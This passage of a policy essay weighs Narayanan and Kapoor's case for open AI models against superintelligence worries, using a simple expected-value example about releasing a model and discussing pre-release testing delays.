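This approach fails when one side considers the other's remedy dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor want more competition and more open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no single failure affects everyone. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. But they admit that the same policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would want a few closely watched developers, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such concentration makes society more fragile, so a government deciding whether to allow a model's release can't satisfy both.

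Suppose releasing a powerful open model would bring a gain of 5 units if AI is a normal technology and a loss of 45 if superintelligence is near, while withholding it brings neither. Releasing it has a positive expected value only if the chance that superintelligence is near is below 10 per cent. Officials then need the kind of probability estimate that no-regret policies were supposed to make unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can undo the release of an open model.

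A delay is one possible compromise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, though they think restrictions can hold back dangerous capabilities for only a few months. Whether that is enough time depends partly on how quickly hospitals and power companies can fix their software, which officials can measure without first agreeing about superintelligence.
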